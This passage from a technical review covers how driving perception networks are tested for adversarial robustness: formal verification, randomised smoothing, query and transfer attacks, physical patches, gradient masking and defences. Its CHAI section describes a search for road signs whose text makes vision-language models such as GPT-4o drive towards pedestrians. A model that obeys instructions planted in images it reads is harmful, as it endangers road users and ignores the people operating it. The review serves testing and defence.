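Branch-and-bound then treats the two states of the neuron as separate cases. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 3x₂ − x₁, which is also at least 0.2. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

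Each additional neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 30 can produce about a billion. Tools drop a case as soon as its bound is positive and process many cases in parallel on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, also adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool's developers report that a new technique cut problem size and running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

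The next edition of this annual competition included a deliberately simple tool that runs PGD and then linear bounds, without branching (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It proved 544 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The difference shows how much branching contributes, although part of it arises because the simple tool ran without a graphics processor.

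Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this lowers ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for classifiers of small colour photographs trained in this way. With a budget of 2/255, one network labelled 85.4% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.3%. For another 14.3%, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds per picture. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. An attack alone could not establish this range. With a budget of 8/255, a network of the same design had an ordinary accuracy of 57.7% and a proved accuracy of 34.6%. Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on these photographs.

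### Traffic signs and detectors in the 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP run all tools on cloud computers of similar cost. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample (an input in the set that violates it) or finish without a result. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2025 and 2026, on the three groups of tasks closest to road perception. The time limits for the two detectors are averages calculated from the total time allowed.

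| Networks | Size | Permitted change | Time limit per task | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters; pictures of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞ budget of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps | 480 s | 0 of 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | Small backbone; images of 52 × 52 pixels | Bounded pixel changes, size not stated | 300 s | 66 of 72 | 0 | 6 |
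| Two CCTSDB-YOLO sign detectors | About 100,000 parameters | Two free input values | 350 s | 11 of 39 | 28 | 0 |

No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 traffic sign tasks. In at least 36 of them, a permitted change to the picture makes the network misclassify the sign, so a better proof method would not have helped. The networks are binarised, meaning that most of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. They labelled between 81.5% and 96.5% of ordinary German signs correctly. The tasks covered only three pictures per network, so the 80% failure rate is weak evidence of how often such classifiers fail in general.

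The tools also differed greatly in how many of these errors they found. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, second-placed Vibecheck found 22, and third-placed PyRAT found one, leaving the other 44 of the 45 tasks undecided. Binarised networks are awkward for gradient search because the function that turns a value into +1 or −1 has a true gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump.

The results for the reduced YOLOv2 detector look much better. α,β-CROWN needed about 2.2 seconds for most of the proofs and 6.6 seconds for the slowest. Vibecheck proved 64 of the tasks but took 21 to 148 seconds for each. The developers had made the detector easier to verify by replacing its main image-processing part with a much smaller one, and had trained it on adversarial inputs. A full-HD camera image has more than 700 times as many values as the detector's input.

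The property was also narrow. It only required the detector to keep at least one sufficiently confident box for the same object, so the detector could satisfy it and still falsely detect a pedestrian elsewhere in the image.

The number of parameters alone does not determine whether a proof succeeds. α,β-CROWN completed all 18 tasks for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of those tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. The share of tasks proved depends heavily on which tasks the proposers chose, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a network is robust.

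A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for another tool, nnenum. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which the organisers can check by running the network. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 tasks on vision transformers, taking one to two seconds each, while α,β-CROWN claimed proofs for 123. The proposers had already removed the pictures for which PGD found errors, so a false claim could easily have gone unnoticed. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that separate software can check, which would also make the proofs more useful in a safety case.

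### Randomised smoothing

All these proofs need the weights. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so a tester with black-box access can apply it to networks that are too large for branch-and-bound. The tester adds random noise to a picture many times, records the label of each noisy copy and takes the most frequent label as the answer. This voting procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed model. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the top class with probability p > ½, no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the smoothed model's label:

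R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, which gives a certified radius of about 0.58 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The formula follows from the worst case. Among classifiers that give the right label to 99% of the noisy copies, the easiest to mislead has a flat boundary with only wrong labels beyond it. Since 1% of the copies fall beyond this boundary, it lies 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 0.58. A smaller shift leaves the picture on the correct side, so more than half of the copies still get the right label. Any other classifier with the same 99% tolerates at least as large a shift.

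The guarantee is probabilistic because the tester estimates p from samples. Suppose the tester picks the likely top class from a few copies and then classifies 688 new ones, all of which receive that label. If p were below 0.99, the chance of this would be less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1%. The tester can therefore state the radius of 0.58 with 99.9% confidence. Even 10,000 new copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 0.80.

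The guarantee also holds only for the smoothed model, not for the original network run once per frame. At 30 frames per second, classifying 688 copies of each frame would require more than 20,000 classifications per second. More noise extends the radius for the same p, but it also hides detail, and the digits on a distant sign may disappear even without an attack.

### Changes outside the proved set

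A radius of 0.58, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour picture, allows each value to change by only about 0.01, or 2.7 steps out of 255. Turning one white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the radius. This guarantee therefore excludes visible stickers, just as a small pixel budget does. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, cite studies that rank printed patches among the most widely used physical attacks on computer vision.

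Rain blurs, brightens and distorts large parts of an image, often by far more than a pixel budget allows. A budget large enough to cover these changes would also allow many images that rain could not produce, and the network would probably fail on some of them. The tester would instead need a mathematical description of the images that rain can produce.

Researchers have begun to write such descriptions for simpler changes. One group of tasks in the 2026 competition covers movements of an indoor camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100, but the examples Ladner and colleagues give are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. In another group, one network generates road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance. The tools had to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen value. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples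 in 12. The eight proofs apply only to images that the first network can generate, which may differ from what a camera records on the road.

The largest omission in these proofs is new scenes. Each proof covers only small changes to one stored image, and Downing and Bultan point out that such an analysis may not generalise to the whole network. A developer cannot prove in advance that the network is robust around a frame that no camera has yet recorded. Running the proof while driving would take too long at present. Even for the reduced detector it takes 2.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres. The proof would also show only that the output is stable. If the network has mistaken a cyclist for a road sign, a proof can confirm that small changes to the image will not alter the mistake.

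## Search without access, by queries and substitute models

Gradient search and branch-and-bound need the network's weights. A tester without the weights can query the network and use its scores or labels to guide the search, or can attack a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the original network.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

To estimate one entry of the gradient, the tester raises one pixel value slightly and records the score, then lowers it by the same amount from its original value and records the score again. The difference between the scores, divided by the difference between the two pixel values, approximates the derivative. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so each step of the search takes 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take 122,880. A 224 × 224 photograph requires 301,056 queries for a single step.

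Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut this cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate the gradient from random directions. The tester draws a noise pattern u that covers the whole picture and queries the picture twice, once with a small multiple σ of the pattern added and once with it subtracted. After n such pairs, the estimate is

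g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P is the score of the wrong label that the tester wants. Patterns that raise P enter the sum with a positive weight, patterns that lower it with a negative one, and patterns without effect drop out. PGD then follows the sign of g instead of the true gradient. With 50 pairs, a step costs 100 queries.

The estimate is much noisier than the exact measurement because 50 directions cannot cover 3,072 dimensions. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the linear example used earlier for FGSM, a step based on 50 pairs gets about 55% of the signs right and shifts the score by about 0.024. This is a tenth of the white-box shift of 0.24 but six times the typical shift from random signs.

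The advantage of NES is that the tester can change the image after every 100 queries and stop as soon as the label changes. It does not measure the gradient more accurately for the same number of queries. The 6,144 queries needed for one exact gradient would be enough for 61 noisy estimates, but if the gradient stayed the same throughout, the average of those estimates would still be less accurate.

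Ilyas and colleagues tried the method on a classifier for ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. They allowed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255, and chose a wrong label at random as the target. The search succeeded for 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. When they could see only the top label and its score, they had to start from a picture of the target class and gradually blend in the original. The success rate then fell to 93.6%, and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

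### One direction at a time

SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, makes no gradient estimate at all:

1. Pick a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, for example a single colour value of a single pixel.
2. Take a small step in that direction and query the score of the correct class. If the score has fallen, keep the step.
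3. If it has not, try the same step in the opposite direction, and keep that one if the score falls.
4. If neither step helps, leave the picture as it was. Continue with a direction not yet used until the label changes.

The first attempt often works, so each direction takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, T kept steps of size s give an ℓ2 change of s√T. With s = 0.2, the value Guo and colleagues used, 100 kept steps give a change of 2.

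On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, SimBA succeeded on every picture with an average of 322 queries, about a twentieth of the number needed to compute one exact gradient. On ImageNet, it needed an average of 1,665 queries to cause any wrong label and succeeded on 98.6% of pictures, while NES needed 28,174 and succeeded on 85.4%. The difference was smaller for targeted searches, where SimBA needed 7,899 queries and NES needed 20,614.

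These results do not translate directly into robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, because the pixel version of SimBA makes relatively few but large changes. A step of 0.2 changes one colour value by 51 out of 255. The tester can instead use smooth wave patterns as directions, which spread each change over the whole picture. On one ImageNet classifier, 98% of these patterns lowered the correct score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The wave patterns reduced the median from 944 queries to 582 but failed on a few more pictures.

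*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks, whereas *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) criticises the large number of iterations it needs. According to Guo and colleagues, the principle behind SimBA suits any task in which the model returns a continuous score. For a detector, the tester could use the confidence of the box around a pedestrian. However, many detectors report only boxes whose confidence is above a threshold. A tester can still use these scores to hide an object, but has no initial score to follow when trying to make the detector report an object in an empty part of the image.

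### Walking along the decision boundary

When a tester can see only the network's labels, small changes to a correctly classified picture are nearly useless, because the label almost always stays the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from a picture that the network already misclassified and moved it towards the original. An untargeted search can start from random noise. To make the network read a stop sign as "100 km/h", the tester would start from a picture of a real 100 km/h sign.

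The Boundary Attack repeats two moves. It first takes a random sideways step that keeps the picture at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it then takes a small step towards the original. The tester keeps the new picture only if its label is wrong too. Close to a flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should land on the wrong-label side, so the algorithm shortens them when far fewer do. The search ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to zero.

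The Boundary Attack's final changes to the pictures were about as small as those from white-box searches. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, its median squared change fell between those of two strong gradient methods. But it used about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool, the faster of the two gradient methods, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

Much of this effort is wasted, because the Boundary Attack discards every failed step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Each round of their method has three parts:

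1. **Find the boundary.** The tester blends the misclassified picture with the original and halves the remaining interval with each query. For a 32 × 32 colour picture and an ℓ2 measure, about 18 queries are enough.
2. **Estimate the direction.** The tester adds small random patterns to the boundary picture and queries the label each time. Patterns that give a wrong label count as +1 and the others as −1. The weighted average of the patterns points away from the correct class.
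3. **Take a step.** The tester moves the picture in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and returns to the first part.

The second part resembles NES with the scores reduced to plus and minus signs. It works only near the boundary, since elsewhere the network would return the same label for every pattern and the average would be noise. The method uses 100 patterns in the first round and slightly more in each later one, so 1,000 queries allow about five rounds.

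On CIFAR-10, these 1,000 queries brought around 70% of the adversarial pictures within 8/255 of the original. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same. An outsider who sees only labels still needs far more queries to force a chosen wrong label than to cause any misclassification. On ImageNet, the median ℓ∞ change after 1,000 queries was about 15/255 for any wrong label and 84/255 for a chosen one. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 2/255 and 23/255.

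*ADBA* (2024) saves more queries by not locating the boundary exactly. It tests two directions at the same distance from the original. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better.

### What the queries cost

The table lists query counts for ImageNet classifiers and converts them to time on a test bench that processes 30 images per second. The label-only version of NES replaces the missing score with the share of noisy copies of the image that the classifier gives the target label, similar to the vote in randomised smoothing.

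| Search | Output used | Aim | Queries per picture | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Label | Any wrong label, half of the pictures within 16/255 | 1,000 (fixed) | 33 seconds |
| SimBA | Scores | Any wrong label | 1,665 (mean) | 1 minute |
| SimBA | Scores | Chosen label | 7,899 (mean) | 4 minutes |
| NES | Scores | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 6 minutes |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Any wrong label, smallest possible change | 1.2 million (mean) | 11 hours |
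| NES, label-only | Label | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 25 hours |

The searches stop at different points, so the rows are not a ranking. The Boundary Attack, for example, keeps shrinking the change to an image long after most people would have stopped noticing it. Traffic-sign classifiers often take much smaller images than these networks, so the number of queries needed to attack them is probably closer to the CIFAR-10 figures.

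A carmaker with a digital test interface can run most of these searches easily. They become harder when the tester has to show pictures to a camera, because sensor noise changes the score even for the same picture. Brendel and colleagues point out that random elements inside a network make it much harder to estimate the gradient from scores, and camera noise should have a similar effect. The tester can repeat each query and average the answers, but this multiplies the number of queries.

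A pattern meant for a real sign also has to work from many distances and angles, as in expectation over transformation. Testing each candidate in 20 simulated views would raise SimBA's 1,665 queries to 33,300, even if the search took no more steps. Pavlitska and colleagues list a feasibility study by Woitschek and Schneider, presented at the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, among earlier work on physical attacks against sign recognition.

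### Substitute models and transfer

A tester can search without querying the target by training a substitute model on similar data, running a white-box search such as PGD on the substitute, and then trying the resulting inputs on the target. If some queries are possible, the tester can also use the target's outputs as training labels for the substitute. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that a version of this method using artificial training images worked for handwritten digits, but nobody had yet shown it to work on more complex images.

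The linear example shows why an adversarial input can transfer between networks with different weights. Suppose the tester sets the sign of each change according to the substitute's weights, and the target's weights have the same sign for a share a of the 3,072 values. The target's score then shifts by

(2a − 1) × 0.24

If the picture's score is 0.1 from the decision threshold, the attack succeeds when 71% of the signs agree. When only 65% agree, the score shifts by just 0.07 and the attack fails.

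Using several substitutes can close this gap. Suppose three substitutes each agree with the target on 65% of the signs, and their disagreements are independent. A majority vote among them matches 72% of the signs, which shifts the score by 0.105, just past the threshold. Extra substitutes that make the same mistakes add nothing, so testers usually combine different architectures. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which ensembles reached success rates of up to 100% in some scenarios.

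A substitute also works better when it resembles the target, because networks with similar architectures and training data are more likely to respond to the same changes. If the tester optimises the input under varied rotations, sizes and lighting, the result depends less on details that only the substitute uses.

Targeted attacks transfer less reliably, because the substitute and the target may place the region of the chosen class differently. Differences in how the systems resize or crop the image can also disrupt a finely tuned pattern. Developers can defend against transfer by training the target on adversarial inputs from various other networks. Brendel and colleagues report that this worked against nearly all attacks in a 2017 competition, but Guo and colleagues did not know whether such defences would also stop an attacker who adapts to the target's outputs.

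A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the substitute may have been a poor imitation of the target model. A tester who has a few queries can combine them with a substitute model. Chen and colleagues describe a version of the Boundary Attack that needs significantly fewer queries because it uses a substitute's gradient to choose more promising steps.

### AdvAD: a patch made on two detectors

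*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the ensemble idea to object detectors. Its method, AdvAD, optimises one printable patch on two substitutes, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. At each step it places the patch on every object the substitutes detect, then adjusts the patch to lower the detectors' confidence and disturb their class scores. It varies the image by rotation, colour and cropping, and blanks out random parts of the patch so that the effect does not depend on one small area. It also shifts the weight between the two detectors during the search and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

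The researchers measured the effect using mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Any patch hides part of the object, so the fair comparison is with a plain grey patch. The table gives mAP in per cent on the COCO photo collection. AdvPatch is an older method that used only a small version of YOLOv5 as its substitute model.

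| Detector | Grey patch | AdvPatch | AdvAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (substitute) | 58.9 | 25.2 | 23.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (substitute) | 47.0 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| SSD (not used in AdvAD's search) | 56.9 | 37.5 | 32.1 |

Only the SSD row shows AdvAD's transfer to an unseen detector. The pattern clearly transferred, lowering SSD's mAP by almost 25 percentage points more than plain grey did. This drop was larger than the one on Faster R-CNN, which the search had used.

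The second substitute probably explains part of AdvAD's advantage over AdvPatch, but the two methods differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues also removed AdvAD's components one at a time. SSD's mAP rose by only 0.1 points without the shifting weights and by 1.0 without the blanking. It fell by 1.8 without the class-score term, so the simpler patch worked better on the unseen detector. Their conclusion that every component contributes does not hold for SSD.

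A patch optimised on two substitutes, Faster R-CNN and SSD, reduced YOLOv5 to 28.2%, while one optimised on YOLOv5 itself and SSD reduced it only to 33.1%. Including the target in the search evidently does not guarantee a better patch. Each combination has only one reported value, so chance may account for some of these differences.

All three detectors date from 2020 or earlier, and none comes from a production car. Zhu and colleagues also put the patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator and photographed printed versions indoors and outdoors. They describe the physical success rates as high, but give only example pictures and no numbers.

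### CHAI: signs that vision-language models obey

A vision-language model can read, so an attacker can try to influence it with words instead of a pixel pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs whose text such a model treats as an instruction. The wording alone was not always enough. When pedestrians were crossing, the model still decided to stop when shown signs with "Go Onward" and "Proceed", but it drove on when "Proceed" appeared in different colours.

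In their black-box search, Burbano and colleagues could submit images and read the model's answers, but they did not use its weights, architecture or training data. They knew the task and the text prompt that the system gives the model. They argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. A carmaker may keep its prompt secret, but an auditor could ask for it.

CHAI first builds a list of phrases. A second language model receives the target's prompt, a description of the vehicle and the attacker's aim, and proposes a short command. The program inserts the command as a high-contrast sign into several images, queries the target and sends the results to the second model, which proposes another phrase. This repeats until the list is complete, which took ten phrases in the experiments.

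Next, CHAI optimises the wording and appearance together. For driving, each candidate sign consists of a phrase, a background colour and a letter colour, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ combinations. The search samples some of them, counts the images in which each one produces the intended answer, and makes features of the best candidates more likely in the next round. This is the cross-entropy method, which shares only its name with the cross-entropy loss. Because the search tests each sign on several images, it avoids signs that succeed in only one view. In a separate task, where a drone chose a rooftop to land on, signs optimised for single images succeeded in 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones. Signs optimised for many images succeeded in 73% of those images and 71% of new ones.

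The driving test used DriveLM, a system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action. Burbano and colleagues took real traffic images from the nuScenes dataset, inserted the signs digitally, and had two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, answer the questions. An attack succeeded if the model chose the action the attacker wanted. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 81.8% of cases on the images used in the search and 81.9% on new ones. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose that action in 2.1% of cases on the new images. Attacks on InternVL succeeded in 51.3% of cases on new images, but the model chose the intended action in 33.1% of cases even without a sign, so the signs raised the rate by only about 18 percentage points.

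Both wording and colour mattered. When the aim was to make GPT-4o proceed, random phrases from the list with optimised colours succeeded in 58% of cases, the listed phrases in plain colours in 66%, and the full search in 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples shown. In one case, the model recognised the pedestrians but still turned left towards them because it treated the sign as a traffic instruction.

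Burbano and colleagues then printed the signs and photographed them from a small robot car, with a second robot blocking its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the second robot and 92.5% with it to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that driving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

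A conventional adversarial patch did much worse in the drone task. Even with white-box access to another vision-language model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and a patch covering 64% succeeded in 40%. Burbano and colleagues also ran a white-box version of CHAI on InternVL, and it performed about the same as the version that used only queries. The white-box version used gradients only to adjust the colours, size, angle and position of a given text, so white-box access could still help find better wording.

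Blocking all text in the image would stop these attacks, but a car has to read genuine signs, including those road workers hold. A model that reads text better may be easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher success on GPT-4o's new images to its better text recognition. They did not test production cars or models trained specifically for driving, so the 81.8% is a component-level result for one general-purpose model on stored images.

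## The same network tested with and without access

A tester who has the weights can still run a black-box search. If an image counts as a failure whenever any search finds an error, adding gradient searches cannot raise the measured robust accuracy, provided the images, budget and aim stay the same.

In the earlier example of 200 sign pictures, PGD alone gave a robust accuracy of 28.5%, and adding a second method lowered it to 22.5%. Suppose the second method was a query search that, on its own, finds errors in 80 of the 190 correctly labelled pictures. A tester without access would then report a robust accuracy of (190 − 80)/200 = 55%. A tester with full access would need to run both searches to reach 22.5%.

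### Gradient masking

Gradient searches miss errors when the gradients point the wrong way or vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this, and a way around each.

Some defences process the picture in a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does 101, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. This does not protect the network. With a budget of 8, the tester can raise the value to 108, which rounds to 112, and the network receives a change of 16. To find such changes, Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding when they compute the output but treat it as if it did nothing when they compute the gradient:

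∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Here g is the preprocessing and f is the network. Each step is slightly wrong, so the search needs more steps, but their overall direction is good enough.

Other defences use randomness. If the software resizes each picture by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next, so the tester has to average gradients over many sizes, as expectation over transformation does. A defence can also pass the picture through a long repeated calculation, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The tester avoids differentiating through this calculation by searching only among pictures that it would leave unchanged.

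Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within each paper's own budget, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. These figures exclude any adversarial training added in the papers. One of the two defences without masking was Mądry and colleagues' training on PGD inputs, whose reported robustness held up.

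The paper also lists results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step search such as FGSM finds more errors than a search with many steps.
- A black-box search finds more errors than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds errors where a gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.
- Some pictures withstand a search with no budget limit at all.

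These signs show that something is wrong with the search, but they don't identify the cause. An unsuitable loss or step size can produce them even when the network's gradients are usable.

### Why AutoAttack includes a query search

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy loss and nine times with a targeted form of the DLR loss, each time for a different wrong class. It also runs FAB, a gradient method that looks for the smallest change causing an error, against nine wrong classes. Each of these runs has 100 steps. The last part, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries to test changes to random square areas of the image, and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

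Croce and Hein included it because most papers tested their defences only with PGD or weaker methods of the same kind, which can all fail for the same reason. Even Auto-PGD, when used with cross-entropy loss, did not beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 11 of 43 classifiers. Croce and Hein attribute such cases mainly to masked gradients.

A score-based search would also fail on the overconfident classifier described earlier if the tester saw only its probabilities, because they round to exactly 1 and small changes to the input would not alter them. A label-only search such as HopSkipJump would still work.

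### YOLOv8 and OpenPilot

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares several attacks on two networks. The first is Supercombo, the network in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver assistance system. The researchers altered the image area showing the car ahead and measured how much this changed the predicted distance. The second is the detector YOLOv8, which they set up to find only stop signs.

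In the table, a positive distance error means the car ahead appears farther away than it is. Recall is the share of stop signs that the detector finds.

| Attack | Access | Distance error, 0–20 m | Distance error, 60–80 m | Stop signs, mAP | Stop signs, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | None | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 70.5% | 63.1% |
| FGSM | White-box | 18.3 m | 4.7 m | 72.7% | 61.0% |
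| Auto-PGD | White-box | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| CAP-Attack | White-box | 29.6 m | 6.8 m | Not run | Not run |
| RP2 | White-box | Not run | Not run | 89.0% | 83.8% |

CAP-Attack, a method for attacking adaptive cruise control, carries its patch from one video frame to the next and adjusts it as the car ahead moves.

As expected, random noise barely changed the distance predictions, FGSM changed them a great deal, and Auto-PGD had roughly twice the effect of FGSM. With Auto-PGD, a car 15 metres ahead would appear to be almost 50 metres away. The researchers suggest that errors were largest at close range because the altered area fills more of the image there.

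On stop signs, the order is reversed, with noise and FGSM doing far more damage than Auto-PGD. This matches two of the warning signs above. Possible explanations are masked gradients or an unsuitable loss, since DLR needs at least three classes and this detector had one. The noise may also have been stronger. The paper states no perturbation budget, number of steps or number of queries, so its results are not enough to choose between these explanations. A tester could investigate by giving every attack the same budget and starting Auto-PGD from the image that FGSM produced. If both used the same loss, Auto-PGD could then not end with a lower loss than FGSM, because it keeps the best point it has found.

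SimBA, the study's only query-based attack, was tested just on stop signs, and its effect on the undefended detector appears in a chart without a numerical value. The study therefore provides little evidence of how black-box and white-box searches compare on either network.

The study shows how much the value of a defence depends on the attack and the task. The researchers tried three kinds of image processing: median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood; random resizing, padding and noise; and rounding pixel values to fewer bits. They also retrained the networks on a mixture of adversarial inputs, and reconstructed clean images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise.

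| Defence | Auto-PGD distance error, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD distance error, 60–80 m | Stop signs under FGSM, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 72.7% |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | 85.5% |
| Randomisation | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | 75.6% |
| Fewer bits | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | 74.0% |
| Training on mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 88.6% |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 97.8% |

Randomisation evidently distorts the distance estimate, making near cars appear farther away and distant cars closer, although it seems to work well at close range. The errors after randomisation were almost the same whatever the attack. Even with Gaussian noise, which had caused an error of only 0.3 metres, the error after randomisation was 4.5 metres at close range and −24.2 metres at long range.

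Median blurring was the best of the three processing methods for stop signs. It raised mAP from 70.5% to 94.6% under Gaussian noise, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% under RP2. The diffusion model gave the best stop-sign results in the table, but it takes one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. The other processing methods take about 20 milliseconds.

Retraining on a single attack could make the detector more vulnerable to another. A detector trained on RP2 images had an mAP of 40.8% under FGSM, compared with 72.7% for the original detector. Training on FGSM or Auto-PGD images gave more even results. A fifth approach, contrastive learning, trains the detector to represent different versions of the same picture similarly. It raised mAP under FGSM only to between 75.7% and 79.7%.

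The paper reports that the distance network trained on mixed attacks had an error of −43.0 metres at long range under Gaussian noise, and attributes this to a trade-off for better protection at close range. That explanation is doubtful because the same network's long-range errors under the other three attacks were below 1.5 metres, and the figure may be a misprint.

The researchers tested all these defences on stored adversarial inputs that they had made against the original networks. For a retrained network, this is a transfer test, and a good result does not show that the network is robust to white-box attacks. A tester with full access would run Auto-PGD again on the retrained network, or compute the gradient through the blurring step, and would probably find more errors. Many of the 2018 defences failed once Athalye and colleagues adapted the search in this way.

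### Four outputs of one network

*Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the direct comparison missing from the 2025 study. Sobh, Hamed and colleagues, working at the car supplier Valeo, attacked a single network, OmniDet, with both white-box and black-box searches. OmniDet processes images from fisheye cameras, and one shared part of the network feeds four outputs, which estimate distance, assign a class to each pixel (segmentation), mark moving objects and draw boxes around objects.

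The researchers ran each search for 50 steps on 100 test images, attacking one output at a time. The white-box search followed the gradient, while the black-box search made 25 noisy copies of the image at every step and combined them according to how well each advanced the attack, similar to NES.

The white-box search did more damage to the attacked output in all eight comparisons, which covered targeted and untargeted attacks on each of the four outputs, but the difference varied widely. In the untargeted tests, the segmentation score fell by 86.8% with white-box access and 26.1% without it, while the detection score fell by 39.8% with access and 39.4% without. In the attacks meant to make near objects appear distant, the white-box search caused a distance error eight times as large as the black-box search did.

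The two searches differed in budget and computing effort. The black-box search ran the network on 1,250 noisy copies per image, whereas the white-box search needed only 50 gradient computations. The researchers also tuned the step sizes separately, on just three images, and the black-box changes turned out larger and less localised. The extra computation and larger changes should both have favoured the black-box search, yet it never did better. That makes the ranking credible for these two methods, but the percentages do not measure the effect of access alone.

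The black-box search was also less selective. When the goal was to make moving objects look stationary, it lowered the motion score by 13.9% and the detection score by 34.7%. The white-box search lowered them by 14.7% and 7.1%. Access to the gradients therefore gives a tester a better chance of finding out whether one output can fail while the others still look normal.

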